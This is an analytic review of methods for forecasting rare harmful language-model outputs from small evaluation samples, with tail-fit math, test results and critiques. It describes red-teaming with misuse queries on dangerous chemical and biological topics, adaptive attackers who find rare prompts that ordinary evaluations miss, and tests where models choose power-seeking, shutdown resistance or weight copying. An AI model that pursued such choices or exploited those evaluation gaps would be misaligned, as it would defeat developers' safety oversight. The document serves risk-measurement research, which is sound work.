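Language models usually choose their answers at random, so the same query can produce a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. The elicitation probability $p$ of a query is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. It is informative even if every answer in a test was harmless, because a query with $p=10^{-3}$ is closer to failure than one with $p=10^{-9}$. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

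$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and plays the part that the loss plays for an image classifier. The score is −2.63 for a probability of $10^{-6}$, −2.44 for $10^{-5}$ and 0.37 for 0.5. It grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so extending a line of scores upwards never gives a probability above 1.

The method, which they call Gumbel-tail, assumes that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls in a straight line once $\psi$ is high enough:

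$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

The excesses over a high threshold are then exponential, so this is a peaks-over-threshold fit with the shape ξ fixed at zero. The level that one query in $n$ exceeds is the $\psi$ at which $S(\psi)=1/n$, or

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ by least squares from the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They then calculate $\psi_n$ for the size of the deployment and convert it back to a probability.

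Suppose the top 1 per cent of evaluation queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1 per cent at least $10^{-5}$. Between these two thresholds, queries become ten times rarer and $-\log_{10}p$ falls from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. A straight line in $\psi$ means that every further factor of ten in rarity multiplies $-\log_{10}p$ by 5/6 again, giving 4.17 for one query in 10,000 and 3.47 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about $3.4\times10^{-4}$, whereas continuing the tenfold growth in $p$ would have given $10^{-3}$.

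The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen risk level. It also gives the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

In the example, if the line holds for the top tenth of queries, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 0.8 per cent. This is more than 20 times the risk of the worst query alone, because it also includes the risks of thousands of slightly less risky queries.

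### The case for a Gumbel tail

Extreme value theory permits a bounded, an exponential-like or a heavy tail, and says nothing about which one elicitation scores should have. In an appendix, Jones and colleagues argue for the exponential-like case by analogy with the scaling laws of training. As developers train a language model with more computation, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. The loss is itself minus the logarithm of a probability. Taking the riskiest of $n$ queries is also a kind of optimisation, with $n$ in place of computation, which suggests

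$$-\ln\left(-\ln\max_i p_i\right)\approx a'\ln n+b'.$$

Growth in proportion to $\ln n$ suggests a Gumbel limit, as with exponential draws. This analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not rule out the other two families, Fréchet and Weibull. For instance, the score would have an upper limit if the best possible query had $p$ below 1.

Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that normal and lognormal tails belong to the Gumbel family but curve. In a normal distribution, one draw in 100 is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 above it. A line through those two points gives 4.6 for one in 100,000, but the correct value is 4.3.

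Fixing ξ at zero has a large effect on the forecast. With ten excesses, the standard error of a fitted ξ would be about 0.3. In the worked example, ξ = −0.3 lowers the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries from $3.4\times10^{-4}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$, and ξ = 0.3 raises it to $2\times10^{-2}$. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, so the precision of the forecast comes mostly from assuming that ξ is zero. Jones and colleagues suggest testing the fit of each extreme-value family as a future improvement.

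### Forecasts tested on held-out queries

The main experiments used requests for dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They fitted the line to the evaluation set and compared its forecast with the true maximum risk in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

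Estimating millions of small probabilities by sampling answers would have taken too much compute, so Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model, or of a key word within that answer. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which makes $-\ln p$ lognormal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

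| Forecast | Test | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Dangerous information, fixed answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | Dangerous information, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | Dangerous information, fixed answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability | Misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
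| Share of system prompts above 0.5 | Misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

In the misuse tests, the Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was too low in 34 per cent of cases, and the log-normal forecast was too low in 72 per cent. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The comparison favours fitting the top of the distribution over fitting all of it. It is little evidence for the Gumbel family in particular, since the maxima of the normal distribution used as the baseline also approach a Gumbel distribution, and the study includes no bounded or heavy-tailed alternative.

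The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, although 72 per cent came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, so the method usually works well but occasionally fails badly. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. For a deployment of 10,000 queries, the average fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

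In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the evaluation set. When a deployment query exceeded 0.5 but no evaluation query did, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 in 75 per cent of cases. These errors are smaller partly because the probabilities were much higher. A query with a true risk of $10^{-5}$ would almost certainly have produced no failures in 500 answers.

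The tests on misaligned choices involve no attacker. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts, each setting up an assistant for a particular job, across 21 fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers put each prompt before two-option questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's weights. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option. The errors for the highest probability are tiny because many of the probabilities are large, and 0.5 and 0.6 differ by only 0.08 orders of magnitude. On questions where no evaluation prompt gave a probability as high as 0.5, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match behaviour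 in open-ended use.

### Using the forecast to direct a search

Red-teamers, who look for failures before release, often have one language model write queries to attack another. With a fixed budget, they can buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. To choose between the two, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 1,000 queries from each of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fitted a line to the tail of each set, and compared Haiku's line at $n$ queries with Sonnet's at $n/c$, where a Sonnet query costs $c$ times as much.

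Suppose the cheap generator has the tail of the worked example. The expensive one costs ten times as much per query but finds higher risks in a sample of the same size. Its top 1 per cent of queries reach a risk of $10^{-5.5}$ and its top 0.1 per cent reach $10^{-4.6}$. The budget buys 100,000 cheap queries or 10,000 expensive ones. The forecast risk of the worst query is $3.4\times10^{-4}$ for the cheap generator and $1.4\times10^{-4}$ for the expensive one, so the cheap generator is the better choice for finding the worst query.

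Across 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecast picked the better generator 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the more common winner. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time.

The fitted tail is better suited to guiding the search here than in GEVMCMC. It sets the budget only once, and a biased fit matters little if it affects both generators equally. But the gain of nine percentage points is modest, and the 223 settings share much of the same data, so they are far from 223 independent trials. The paper also doesn't test the simplest alternative, which needs no fitted tail and uses the same samples to compare the best of $m$ queries from the generator that uses less compute with the best of $m/c$ queries from the other.

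### Better estimates of each query's risk

The same information can take many forms, so the probability of one fixed answer is a poor estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the probability of any harmful answer directly, using importance sampling with answers drawn from a steered model, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Harmful answers that are unlikely in a single sample do appear over many samples. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 benchmark requests, but 10,000 sampled answers per request included at least one harmful answer for 74 per cent of them.

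The estimated risk also depended on how a request was worded. Another language model wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimate often changed by several orders of magnitude. One estimate per request is therefore a poor guide to deployment, where users will phrase the same request in many ways.

To move from single queries to a deployment, the paper asks how likely the worst of $n$ new queries is to exceed a risk level τ. For independent queries from one distribution, the answer is

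$$1-\Pr(\text{risk}\le\tau)^n.$$

If 1 per cent of queries exceed τ, for example, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 new queries will exceed it. The test randomly split the 7,725 paraphrases into an evaluation set (30 per cent) and a deployment set (70 per cent), and the predictions closely matched the results on the deployment set.

Although the paper mentions extreme value theory, the analysis in its appendix uses the observed distribution of risks and does "not rely on these asymptotic limits". Because the analysis doesn't fit a parametric tail, it cannot predict a risk above the highest one in the evaluation set. The formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a deployment query will exceed a level just below that highest risk, but no chance that one will exceed a level just above it. Yet with a random 30/70 split, the riskiest paraphrase overall lands in the deployment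 set 70 per cent of the time.

The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated by factors of 10 to 900. The random split made the task easier still, because each request had 25 paraphrases and nearly every request had some in the evaluation set. The deployment set therefore mostly contained new wordings of requests that had already been evaluated. Keeping all paraphrases of a request on the same side of the split would have been a harder and more realistic test.

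The two approaches could be combined by using better estimates of $p$ to supply the ten highest scores for a Gumbel-tail fit, as Parulekar and Liu propose for their own estimates. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report that their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to identify which prompts a small model would ever answer harmfully, and that it outperformed importance sampling. With any of these methods, choosing the ten highest estimates will tend to select queries whose risk the method has overestimated, so a forecast would need fresh samples for those ten.

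### How much ten scores can support

The published forecasts have no uncertainty bands, which Jones and colleagues list among future improvements. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, ten scores determine its slope only to within about a third. In the worked example, changing the slope by a third in either direction moves the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries to $1.2\times10^{-4}$ or $8.4\times10^{-4}$. For a billion queries, the forecast is 2 per cent, with a corresponding range of 0.4 to 7 per cent. The ten highest scores always span a single factor of ten in rarity, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line over six more factors of ten, although Jones and colleagues write that reaching billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

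Schwarzer and Niekum calculated this error for 44 evaluation and 891 deployment inputs. With a perfectly straight tail, the typical error was equivalent to misjudging the deployment's size by a factor of 25. Part of the error is a bias towards forecasts that are too high, which would help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is one in 1,780. This discrepancy is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, so the fitted line tilts upwards. The direction of the regression adds to the tilt. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias for an exponential tail, but the random error remains.

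Real data can also depart from the straight line. One test covered eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The risk was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the median forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment size. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. This test is harsh because it uses the worst size for each model and because the top ten prompts make up nearly a quarter of the sample.

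For a closely related score, larger samples changed the direction of the error. Forecasts of Qwen3-0.6B's highest score were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and ten times as many for deployment, but too high with 25,000 evaluation prompts and the same ratio. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that this score and two of the three others in their main comparison have a ceiling, which a straight line would overshoot, but their further checks could not confirm it. A developer cannot assume that the forecasts will always overstate the risk, or that a larger sample will leave the errors unchanged.

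### Training the model to match its forecast

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the evaluation set to the deployment set. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A variant meant to leave the model almost unchanged cut the error by a factor of 4.4 on a harder version of the game and 3.2 on toxic prompts.

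The method needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set during training, so it makes most sense for developers who will need many later forecasts. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. For example, the password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum found no leaks when they checked full replies from their trained 4-billion-parameter models. But their first runs on toxic prompts improved the forecasts and left the models unable to write usable replies.

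### Queries that the evaluation set lacks

All these forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Even if they are, a small sample can miss a rare and dangerous kind of query, just as random draws around an image can all miss the highest peak. If one query in 10,000 uses a new trick, an evaluation set of 1,000 will contain no example 90 per cent of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. When the evaluation set misses the trick, its ten highest scores come from the wrong part of the distribution, and fitting a better curve to them would not help.

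A change in the distribution can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still differ by any amount in their extremes. Changing two queries in a million barely alters the distribution but can determine the worst query in a million. The tail that Jones and colleagues measured also depends partly on the program that wrote the queries. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary.

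A developer who can put an upper bound on the change can adjust the forecast for it. If high-risk queries will be at most ten times as common in deployment as in evaluation, the forecast should use ten times the number of queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from $3.4\times10^{-4}$ to $1.3\times10^{-3}$. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest running beta tests and refitting the line as real queries arrive.

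Queries are not independent, because users copy each other's prompts. A million queries may therefore contain far fewer distinct ones, in which case the worst-query forecast tends to be too high. The number of harmful answers can still be much larger than expected, because people are especially likely to share and reuse prompts that elicit them.

### Attackers who adapt

The assumption of a fixed distribution fails most clearly when someone is trying to defeat the model. An attacker who sees a query fail can revise it, and an optimiser can produce text that no sample of ordinary queries would contain. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt, but their experiments include only non-adaptive attackers.

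They reply that searching for failures by optimisation has faults too. An optimiser may find a failure so rare that it would never occur in use, which is a false alarm. It may also miss failures, because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops at a local optimum. They recommend weighing the assumptions behind forecasting against those behind optimisation.

The reply is convincing for accidental failures, where rarity matters, but only its second half holds against a deliberate attacker. A prompt that would appear once in a trillion ordinary queries is not a false alarm if someone can find it in an afternoon and post it online. A low forecast can't replace a search for such prompts, because it covers only queries like those in the evaluation set.

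*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also estimates risk relative to a specified input distribution. It observes that automated red-teaming finds severe failures but doesn't measure how probable they are. Ordinary sampling, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic conversations but becomes imprecise for very rare behaviours. Eshra and colleagues generate prompts from a distribution defined in advance, then use multilevel splitting to reach the rare prompts that trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs only the model's replies and can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations, without fitting a tail distribution. The estimated probability depends on which model defines the prompt distribution, and they advise using it for controlled comparisons between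 models, not as a rate to expect in deployment.
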